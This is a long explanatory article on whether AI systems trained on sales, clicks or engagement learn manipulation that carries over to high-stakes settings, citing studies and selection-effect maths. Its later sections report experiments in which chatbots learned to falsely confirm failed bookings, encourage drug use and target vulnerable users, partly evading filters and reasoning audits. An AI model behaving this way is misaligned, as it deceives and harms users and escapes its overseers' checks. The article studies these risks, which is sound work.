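# Do marketing and engagement uses of AI build manipulative skills that transfer to high-stakes settings?

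## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Companies use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sell products, write advertisements and keep people talking. Some retrain the models on records of which messages worked. One worry is that this makes a model better at manipulating people, or more likely to try, and that the change carries over when someone uses the model for an election campaign, medical advice or a pension decision.

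Suppose an online furniture retailer has a chat assistant on its website that answers shoppers' questions. The retailer records whether each conversation ends in a sale, and every week it uses those records to update the assistant to write more like it did in the conversations that sold something. Nobody tells the assistant to pressure shoppers, and most rules would treat this as a low-risk use of AI.

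The furniture retailer is fictional, but similar systems exist. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, and calls selling "multi-turn persuasion under asymmetric incentives". In a trial on 100 live websites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with having no agent. That figure comes from the company that sells Javo. The company froze the model before the trial, so Javo did not learn week by week as the retailer's model does.

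The worry about the retailer's assistant breaks down into a chain of five claims:

1. The reward favours influence. A model scored on sales gains by changing what shoppers do, as well as by finding them the right sofa.
2. Some of that influence is manipulation. False urgency, guilt and misleading claims also sell sofas, and the training does not weed them out.
3. The skill, or the readiness to use it, ends up in something reusable, such as a model that the supplier goes on to sell to other customers.
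4. It transfers to high-stakes settings, where a changed belief or decision can do serious harm: voting, health, personal finance, or the human oversight of AI itself.
5. The rules do not notice, because they class the assistant by the shop it works in.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A shopping agent at the Chinese retailer JD.com shows how the claim about reward might fail. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on logged conversations that had ended in a purchase, and rewarding it for ranking the purchased item near the top of its recommendations. The reward for placing the item at rank $r$ is $1/\log_2(1+r)$ down to tenth place and zero below that, so first place earns 1 and second about 0.63. Because every sale had already happened, the model could not raise its score by talking a hesitant shopper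 into buying. It could only get better at predicting what the shopper would choose. After training, it ranked the purchased item first in 41 percent of test conversations, up from 27 percent. The older assistant may have steered some of those purchases, in which case the new one learned to repeat the steering. Javo's training is closer to the worrying case, because it favours whatever the seller wrote just before a customer moved towards buying.

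There is still a general reason to expect many commercial systems to be rewarded for influencing people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a 2023 paper on how to define the term, argues that a system able to influence people easily will often have an incentive to change them, since its reward usually depends on what they do. Even so, the system might influence people only by giving clear answers to good questions. A manipulative sales pitch might come from written instructions that the retailer later deletes, rather than from anything the model has learned. A habit of warning that stock is running low might have no counterpart in a conversation about chemotherapy. The last claim concerns the rules rather than the model's behaviour. If the rules do catch manipulation, the model may be just as manipulative, but somebody has a duty to deal with it. The following sections test the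 claims in this order.

### How training changes a language model

A language model is a network with numbers, called weights, that set how strongly its parts act on one another. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months. With text, they mostly train it to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for a particular task. Much of the text comes from the internet, so it presumably includes many sales pitches, and the model has been trained on them before any retailer uses it.

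Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of the output they want and adjust its weights so that similar output becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The reward can come from a person's rating, an automatic check, or sales.

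Javo was trained using a version of this process. Its developers started with Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on 1.65 million examples of what a seller wrote next. They then used 190,000 pairs of seller messages taken from matching points in different conversations. In each pair, one message came before progress, such as a booking or a stated wish to buy, and the other came before a stall or an exit. This training made the model more likely to write the first kind of message and less likely to write the second. Another 34,000 examples taught it limits, such as not offering discounts outside the shop's policy and not making product claims that aren't in the shop's catalogue.

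Suppose the furniture shop's AI often gives one of two replies when a shopper hesitates over the price. It mentions either the 30-day return policy or that few sofas are left. If the second reply is followed by more sales, the weekly update makes it more common, without anyone at the retailer having to choose it or even see it.

The shopper uses a system that combines the model with a chat window, written instructions (the prompt), a product search and filters that block some output. One company often supplies the model and another builds the assistant. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, while fine-tuning alters either those weights or a small set of extra ones attached to them.

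### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The most useful definitions for this question come from researchers at Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets them out, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates them for experiments. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, either by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

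Manipulation therefore does not require a lie. Someone can make a customer feel guilty without saying anything untrue. It does not have to be hidden either, although an influential definition treats it as hidden influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define its terms, gives the guilt trip as the classic counterexample, because the target often knows what is going on.

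Intention is harder to establish. When a phrase became common because it preceded sales, it isn't clear that anyone planned it. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative output by its likely effect on a person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition, but they count eight kinds of wording, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. The workable test for the retailer's assistant is also how the message affects the shopper's reasoning, whatever one thinks about machine intentions.

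Both papers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, because it undercuts a person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm is any harm that results from the changed belief or action. A shopper whom the assistant frightens into buying a sofa she turns out to love has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is honestly persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Legal definitions lean towards outcomes, which makes manipulation in a shop look safe, because an unwanted lamp is a small loss, but the same pressure applied to a pension could cost someone their savings.

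The definitions are clear enough on paper. Advertising blurs them quickly. Suppose the assistant writes this to a shopper who has mentioned her children and the alcove where the sofa will go:

> We have two of these left, and the next delivery is in five weeks. Each one is 2.1 metres wide, so you may want to measure the alcove before you order. You can return it within 30 days.

Or suppose it writes this:

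> Only two left, and they won't last the night! You told me your family deserves a proper living room. Don't let them down now.

Both messages make the same claim about stock, though most people would call the first honest and the second manipulative. If the warehouse holds two sofas, the claim is true and the shopper has good reason to want to know it. If it holds two hundred, even the calm message is deceptive, because it contains a lie. A rater who sees only the conversation cannot tell which is the case. Akbulut and colleagues define false urgency partly as "emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity", so that rater could flag a true stock warning and pass a false one.

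The remaining differences are matters of degree. The second message leaves out the delivery date and the return policy. El-Sayed and colleagues count such cherry-picking as a way to distort a choice, but no advertisement can include everything. Both messages also use what the shopper said about herself. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky mechanism they list, because fitting a sound argument to a person's needs does no harm, but they warn that it can also make a manipulative appeal more effective. Mentioning the alcove is the harmless kind of personalisation, while mentioning the family is the kind that supports a manipulative appeal. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

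Developers can still roughly separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion. *IB-RL* (2026) scores sales dialogues with a table that deducts points for a false "lowest price", exaggerated guarantees or manufactured urgency, and adds points for verifiable evidence. A rule like this catches blatant cases, as long as whoever applies it can check the facts.

Borderline cases are much harder to classify. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find manipulative wording in political conversations. On clear examples, it agreed with expert labels about 95 percent of the time. On a set chosen for its difficult cases, its agreement with human raters fell to 57 percent. Experts who reviewed a small sample of those cases barely agreed with the model (0.15 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) and agreed with lay raters no better than chance. Because the researchers chose these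 cases for their difficulty, the figures are weak evidence about ordinary conversation. Sales talk probably has more borderline cases than most conversation, though, because it is full of deadlines and limited offers. A "manipulation rate" for a sales assistant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who drew the line and whether they checked that claims about limited stock were true.

### Capability, propensity and efficacy

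"This model is manipulative" can mean at least three things. Capability is what a model can do when someone asks or trains it to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Propensity is how often a model does something without being told to. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they interact with it. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's public account of its work, describes efficacy as whether the AI changes minds and propensity as how often it tries to.

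To measure the capability of the furniture shop's assistant, a tester tells it to write a guilt trip and judges the result. To measure propensity, the tester counts guilt trips in ordinary conversations where nobody asked for one. To measure efficacy, the tester compares shoppers who talk to the assistant with shoppers who don't.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a mathematical reason for keeping capability and propensity apart. In a standard model of testing, the chance of success at a task rises steadily with capability:

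$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's level, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More is always better. A propensity often has a best range instead, with a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, so the authors multiply two such curves together:

$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

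The product is high between the limits and falls outside them. They tested this on traits such as risk aversion, and predicted models' behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. They did not test sales pressure, but it seems to fit the same pattern. An assistant loses sales if it never suggests buying, and also if it nags people until they leave the site. Rewarding sales would then push the model towards whatever amount of pressure sells best, which may not be the amount that leaves shoppers free to think.

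Training can also change how often a model manipulates people without changing how well it does so. For example, fine-tuning might make guilt trips more frequent but no more skillful. That would matter a good deal to shoppers but very little to a propagandist, who can ask for a guilt trip outright and cares only how good it is. A model that rarely manipulates people in everyday use may still be highly capable of it on request, and a test of its everyday behavior will not detect that capability.

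Neither implies efficacy. In DeepMind's experiments, more frequent manipulative wording did not reliably go with more changed minds. A large effect on people does not prove manipulation either, because good information also changes minds, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The same caution applies to commercial figures. Tannenbaum found that, among visitors who used the chat, conversion (the share who took the action the business wanted) was 21.6 percent higher with Javo than with a leading general-purpose model given the same prompt, tools and filters. This is evidence that sales training made a model more effective at selling. Returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits set in advance. That counts against crude deception, but the count of unsupported claims would miss a guilt trip, which contains no product claim.

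Transfer occurs when a change produced by training in one setting also appears in a setting where the model was not trained. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on politics, marketing, public health, online shopping and charity as a single field, and finds common methods across it, such as live dialogue and messages fitted to the person. These shared methods make transfer plausible but don't show that it happens. Showing that requires comparing the model before and after training, separately for skill and for readiness. If the retailer's assistant is good at persuading voters, the sales training accounts only for its improvement over the same model before that training.

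## Find out what the system is rewarded for and where its learning is kept

An assessment of a deployment should start with what the training rewards and what it changes, both of which the operator can usually look up. The training may reward clicks, sales, return visits, or a match with what the customer already wanted. If a shop's assistant sells more because someone rewrote its prompt, the change stays in that shop until somebody copies the text. But when the supplier gets the same increase by retraining a model that hundreds of businesses share, all of them get the change at the next update.

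### Advertising text and clicks

The best-documented case is a Facebook tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. Meta's first version imitated a set of curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company then trained a successor, AdLlama, on clicks. Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same ad while keeping the picture and target audience unchanged, so Meta already had records of which wording drew more clicks. The team turned these records into about 7 million pairs of texts and used them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores text. On new pairs, the reward model identified the text with more clicks about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama 2 model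 to write text that scored well, with penalties for length and for drifting too far from the starting model.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7 percent more clicks per view, a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per hundred views. Based on the standard error that Jiang and colleagues report, the plausible range is roughly 1 to 13 percent, so it is fairly certain that AdLlama increased clicks but unclear by how much. Even a reward model barely better than chance seems to have been enough to change what people clicked on.

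The team used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. A click therefore earned the same reward whether the ad had informed the reader or misled them. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, which would stop some false claims, but advertisers want clicks too. When the team trained the model for too long, its scores kept rising while its text became repetitive or irrelevant, so they used a second reward model and a small round of human ratings to choose an earlier version. These checks caught bad writing, but a well-written false promise could have passed them.

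Meta's tool also shows that marketing uses are not always low-stakes. Of the 17,217 advertisers who received AdLlama, 716 worked in healthcare, pharmaceuticals or biotechnology, and they used the same model as the restaurants and clothes shops.

### Marketing email

Companies train language models to write emails in much the same way. In 2024 Panagiotis Angelopoulos, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra fine-tuned a model on the results of A/B tests, in which a company sends different versions of a message to random groups and compares the response. Their model's subject lines got more clicks than human-written ones, according to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025).

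That later paper concerns companies that cannot run such tests and have only records of what they published and what happened next. These records can mislead because other things change at the same time. If the furniture retailer warned of low stock mainly during its January sale, the warnings will look effective even if the discounts caused all the extra sales, and a model trained on those logs will issue more warnings. Training can therefore make a manipulative phrase more common even if the phrase persuades nobody. Javo's training pairs also came from logged conversations and have the same weakness.

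Training on results may also add less than the click studies suggest. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran three randomized trials at Wine Access, an online wine shop whose newsletter promotes one bottle at a time. Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* reports that in two trials, emails from a model trained on five years of the shop's best-performing emails earned about the same profit as emails from its three staff writers. In the third, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude a simple prompt, and Claude's emails did significantly better than the writers', with projected annual profit on the featured bottles of about $5.5 million, compared with $5 million. Each trial lasted two weeks, and the AEA RCT Registry's *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* lists groups of 9,000 customers for one of them.

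Claude, a general model with no training on the shop's own sales, could match professional copywriters. It never competed with the custom model in the same trial, so the results don't show that prompting beats training. But much of what makes a commercial assistant persuasive is probably there before the business trains anything. Javo's advantage over a general-purpose model with the same prompt and tools suggests that sales training can still help.

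### Companion apps and engagement

Chai runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company got people to keep chatting with these characters for longer. The chatbot, a small model by current standards called GPT-J, wrote four candidate replies to each message. A reward model scored all four, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The company did not change the chatbot's own weights in these experiments.

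The reward model learned from what users did. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another if the user did not press the button for a different reply. A third version required both. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users, gave another group the plain chatbot, and followed all of them for thirty days.

| What counted as a good reply | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
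|---|---|---|
| The user went on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user did not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

"We optimize for engagement" is too vague an answer from an operator, because the reward that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. Rewarding a character when the user sends another message encourages it to make people feel bad about saying goodbye as well as to be interesting. When a user asks for a different reply, the company at least learns that the user disliked something.

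### Advertising inside chatbots, and agents that buy

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported a rate of $3 billion by early December, though that rate was calculated from the days around Cyber Monday. The Conversation's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) describes advertising moving into Google's Gemini too. OpenAI's announcement includes the heading "Where decisions take shape" and lists decisions such as planning a renovation and looking for a job.

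OpenAI uses a separately fine-tuned language model to read the conversation and propose ads, and a different system to write the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and an auction follows, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

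This design removes the most direct route to manipulation, in which the model that answers a question about mattresses is rewarded when the user clicks on a mattress. But according to EconoTimes, the systems are separated so that a slow or broken advertising service doesn't delay a reply. They could still share data when the company trains its next model. Advertising can also encourage manipulation indirectly. Advertising revenue grows with use, so a company that sells advertisements has a reason to reward its chatbot for long or frequent conversations, even if no advertiser influences an answer. Showing that any company acts on this incentive would require evidence about the training itself.

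Sales chat and personal shopping agents can look alike to the customer even when they are trained towards different goals. Javo's training is aimed at closing a sale, while JD.com's is aimed at predicting the shopper's choice. An agent that buys on someone's behalf could learn from either signal. If its operator takes a commission on each order and trains on completed orders, the agent gets more reward by discouraging its user from comparing prices any further. If the operator trains on whether people keep what they bought and would choose it again, that extra reward mostly disappears.

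### How selection spreads a trait nobody asked for

Most of these systems share a simple structure. The developer wants high reward but does not want the model to drift too far from where it started, because a model that drifts too far writes nonsense. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model writes message $y$, let $r(y)$ be the reward for that message, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting. Training then looks for the new model $\pi$ that maximizes

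$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. AdLlama's training used this expression with the length penalty added. The best possible solution has an exact form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

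Each message's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the message's reward. $Z$ is the number that makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

Now take any trait of a message and give it a score $s(y)$, for example 1 if the message misleads and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the average of such a trait changes. In the notation used here,

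$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(s,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s, r)}{\beta}$$

The approximation holds when the penalty is large compared with the differences in reward. The covariance is positive when messages with the trait tend to get a higher reward than messages without it. Misleading messages therefore become more common if they sell even slightly better than the rest.

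Suppose that 5 percent of the furniture assistant's messages mislead, and that 5 percent of those lead to a sale, against 4 percent of the honest ones. Each week the retailer retrains the assistant so that it writes each kind of message in proportion to the sales it brought in. Out of 10,000 messages, 500 mislead and produce 25 sales, while the other 9,500 produce 380. The misleading share of the next week's messages is 25 out of 405, or 6.2 percent. Each further round multiplies the odds by the same ratio, 5 to 4, so after $n$ rounds the share $p_n$ satisfies

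$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 1.25^{\,n}$$

That gives 14 percent after five weeks, about 33 percent after ten and 82 percent after twenty. Keeping messages in proportion to sales is a special case of the exponential formula, where $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of the conversion rate. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) connects penalized reinforcement learning to fine-tuning on examples weighted by reward in the same way.

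The numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result. If misleading messages convert at 3 percent, their share falls to 0.3 percent after ten rounds, because selection removes messages that sell badly. The result depends just as much on how the retailer defines a sale. If 25 percent of misled buyers return the sofa and only 5 percent of other buyers do, the misleading messages produce 3.75 lasting sales per hundred and the honest ones 3.8. A retailer that counts sales only after the return period ends would then see the misleading share shrink slowly, even with no rule about honesty.

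The effect of repeated training depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. If it is always the original model, training reaches the optimum and stays there, however many rounds it runs. If it is the previous round's model, the drift accumulates, and ten rounds with penalty $\beta$ end up where a single round with $\beta/10$ would. AdLlama had one round of training on past data. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training as a next step, and Irvine and colleagues planned a similar loop at Chai.

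Selection is a more serious worry for large shared systems than for a retailer tuning its own assistant, because chance has less effect at scale. A shop with 1,000 messages a week would get only two or three sales from its 50 misleading ones. It could easily get one or four by luck, which would put the next week's misleading share anywhere from about 3 to 10 percent. That range is much wider than the one-point rise expected from selection. A supplier that pools the records of a thousand such shops would have some 2,500 sales from misleading messages, enough for the one-point rise to occur reliably.

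Stronger training can also change the direction of the drift. Shapira and colleagues point out that the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards. For example, most misleading messages might sell poorly while one false claim, that the shop closes tonight, sells extremely well. Gentle training would then make misleading messages rarer overall, but harder training would fill the assistant's conversations with that false claim. Reassuring results from a pilot with a high penalty are therefore weak evidence about a later version with a low one.

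A trait that never occurs cannot spread in this way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, confirmed in a simulated system that a trait with no effect on reward rose or fell according to its correlation with quality, and did not change when no output had it. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on giving the right answer. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the finished models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following the hint had earned more reward in training than guessing among four options, so the habit spread, and it persisted even where it led to wrong answers. The covariance formula closely tracked the change. Arithmetic in a model with half a billion parameters is very different from selling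 products, but the experiment shows that rewarding only correct answers can produce a bad habit.

In marketing, *From What Works to Why It Works* studied fine-tuning on headline tests and found that ordinary training raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent, about a 110-fold increase in the odds. It also found more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary. According to Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, the data came from Upworthy, a website known for its clickable headlines. No word makes a headline 110 times as likely to get a click, so the training must have amplified a much smaller advantage. Some stories are shocking, so the figure measures a shift in style and not a rate of manipulation.

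The study's remedy was to give the model tested explanations of why headlines work, such as a gap in the reader's knowledge or a clear protagonist. These explanations were meant to limit the direction in which training moves the model, while the penalty $\beta$ limits how far it moves. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38 percent of the time, compared with 31.5 percent for headlines from the ordinary method. Penalizing clickbait directly did not improve the headlines as broadly.

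### Where the learning ends up

A commercial system can store the results of selection in at least five places, which differ in how easily someone can reuse their contents for another purpose.

| Place | What it holds | How it could be used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Habits of wording and response | Every customer who runs the same weights gets them, on any subject |
| Reward model | A way of scoring text for clicks, sales or return visits | A developer can attach it to another chatbot or train a new model with it |
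| Logs | Conversations and what followed them | Anyone who holds them can train new models, even after deleting the old one |
| Prompts | Written instructions, including sales tactics | Anyone can copy them, but anyone with access can also read and delete them |
| Customer profiles | Facts and guesses about particular people | Useful to any business that deals with the same people |

Chai's experiments show that a reward model can carry the learning without the chatbot's weights. Irvine and colleagues attached the same reward model to a second chatbot, which other developers had fine-tuned differently. The reward model lengthened conversations by about as much as it had with Chai's own chatbot, roughly 37 percentage points on the scale they used. Both chatbots were used for the same kind of casual chat, so this is evidence of reuse across models but not across subjects. A company that deletes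 a chatbot but keeps its reward model has kept most of what it learned about holding people's attention.

Logs may be even more valuable. At Chai, ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. The company also publicly released 50 million anonymized partial conversations, with their labels, so that others could build engaging chatbots.

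An advantage of choosing among replies, rather than retraining, is that the effect has a limit. If 5 percent of a chatbot's candidate replies mislead and the system picks one of four, the misleading share cannot exceed 19 percent, even if the reward model prefers a misleading reply every time. The share also stays steady as long as nobody retrains the chatbot or changes the reward model. Once the company trains the chatbot on the chosen replies, more of its candidate replies mislead, which raises the limit.

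Putting the learning into the weights does not always work, either. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes an attempt to fine-tune a model to write email subject lines that would bring users back to a website. The training data was skewed towards lines from an older rule-based system, and the new model mostly reproduced those lines word for word. The final system used ChatGPT to write candidates and a reward model to choose among them. So an operator who reports fine-tuning a model may have changed very little about what it can do.

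A retailer that tests prompts differs clearly from a supplier that retrains a shared model. The retailer might try fifty sets of instructions and keep the one that sells most. This is still selection, and the winning instructions may well tell the assistant to mention low stock at every opportunity. But the underlying model doesn't change. A compliance officer can read the offending sentence, and deleting it removes the tactic unless someone reuses the test records. For this retailer, the third claim in the chain, that the skill or readiness ends up in something reusable, is true only of the written instructions.

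The supplier, by contrast, pools conversations from many shops, so it can detect small differences in sales. It stores what the model learns from them in the weights, which nobody can read like a prompt. If a clinic or a pension adviser later rents the same model, it gets those changed weights too, which may or may not affect what the model tells a patient. The supplier can prevent this carryover by keeping a separate set of added weights for each customer, or by barring sales-trained versions from other uses.

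### What to ask the operator

- What exactly earns the reward, and when do you count it? A sale on the day, a sale after returns and a customer who comes back in a year can favour different messages.
- Did the records come from random tests or from ordinary logs? Ordinary logs can teach the system habits that only happened to come before a sale.
- What changes when a message does well: the prompt, the choice among candidate replies, a customer's own added weights, or a model that other customers share?
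- Does each round of training start from the original model or from the last one, how many rounds have there been, and how strong is the penalty for drifting?
- What share of messages misled customers before training, and what is the share now? Whoever did the counting should have been able to check claims against stock, prices and policies.
- Who may use the logs, the reward model and the customer profiles, and what happens to them when the contract ends?
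- If the product carries advertising, do clicks on advertisements, purchases or time spent in conversation ever enter the training of the model that writes the answers?
- Have you kept a working copy of the model from before the commercial training? Without one, nobody can measure what the training changed.

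## Check whether the reward favours manipulation

Training on sales or ratings makes manipulation more common only if manipulative messages earn more reward than honest ones. That depends on who gives the reward and what they can find out. For example, a false claim that a sofa is almost sold out is more likely to win a sale if the shopper can't check the stock level. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which language models play the shoppers, voters or patients, but some comes from products with millions of users.

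### Chatbots trained to please their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, which are language models playing the human side of a conversation. They set up four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy-talk.** The user describes a temptation, such as going back to heroin, and gives a high rating to a chatbot that encourages it.
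- **Booking-assistance.** The user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or ticket. The booking tool fails, but only the chatbot sees the error message.
- **Action-advice.** The user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication. If the user goes ahead, it feels good at first, and the ratings rise.
- **Political-questions.** The user hints at a political position and gives high ratings for agreement.

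The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, it held a new batch of conversations with a model playing the user, which scored its replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as approved and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as rejected. They then used KTO, a training method that makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely, and began the next round with the updated chatbot. The furniture retailer's weekly update works the same way, but uses sales instead of ratings.

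Before training, the chatbot mostly behaved well, apart from some bad advice in the action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. The chatbot told a recovering addict to take a small hit of heroin before a food critic's visit. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug wouldn't make much difference. It confirmed a restaurant booking that it had failed to make, and it praised Stalin to a user who had asked about violence in politics. The false confirmation is plain deception, and the advice to the transplant patient is manipulation by misrepresentation.

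Williams and colleagues set up the ratings to reward harmful replies, so these results don't show how often real people would reward them. They do show that once such replies were rewarded, chance variation in the output of a safety-trained model was enough for training to find them. The method had no special way of searching for harmful tactics.

The researchers also gave some trained models a private scratchpad for reasoning before they replied. A few passages looked like deliberate plans to exploit the user, but much more often the model justified the rewarded advice as good for the user. An auditor who searches a model's reasoning for bad intentions could therefore miss most of the manipulation.

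### Manipulation aimed at 2 percent of users

Few people in therapy would rate advice to take heroin highly, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of therapy-talk in which 98 percent of users rewarded sensible advice and only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot received a short memory of each user, as some commercial chatbots do. For the vulnerable 2 percent, this memory included a trait such as believing the chatbot's advice is infallible.

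After training, the chatbot gave harmful advice to the vulnerable users and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. In one comparison, two users with the same name and history sent the same message about shouting at kitchen staff. The chatbot encouraged the independent user to explore the causes of his anger, but told the trusting user that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more.

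The chatbot also learned to target vulnerable users when they weren't described as gullible. In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable. In one experiment, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. It made more mistakes when the only clues were subtle differences in wording or the user's second message, behaving harmfully in about 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

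A habit that raises ratings among 2 percent of users and changes nothing for the rest still raises the average rating, so training can select for it. A company therefore can't rely on most of its customers being sensible. If the data includes enough customers who aren't, and some way to tell them apart, the model can learn to treat them differently.

### Safeguards that missed it

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. In therapy-talk, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Second, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training the chatbot on the rest. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped,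 but no version worked best in every setting.

In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. In one conversation, the ticket system failed and the user had mentioned a worry about reading subtitles at a film festival. The chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This reply contains no false statement, and a reader who didn't know about the failed booking would probably think it helpful. In therapy-talk, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

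Standard tests helped even less. The researchers ran the trained models through two published tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
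| Therapy-talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored slightly better than the untrained one, presumably because nobody in the tests looked vulnerable. The chatbot with added safety data scored better than the untrained one on all three tests but still encouraged people to harm themselves. A supplier that answers a question about manipulation with a good sycophancy score has therefore given almost no evidence about whether its chatbot targets particular users.

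### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts

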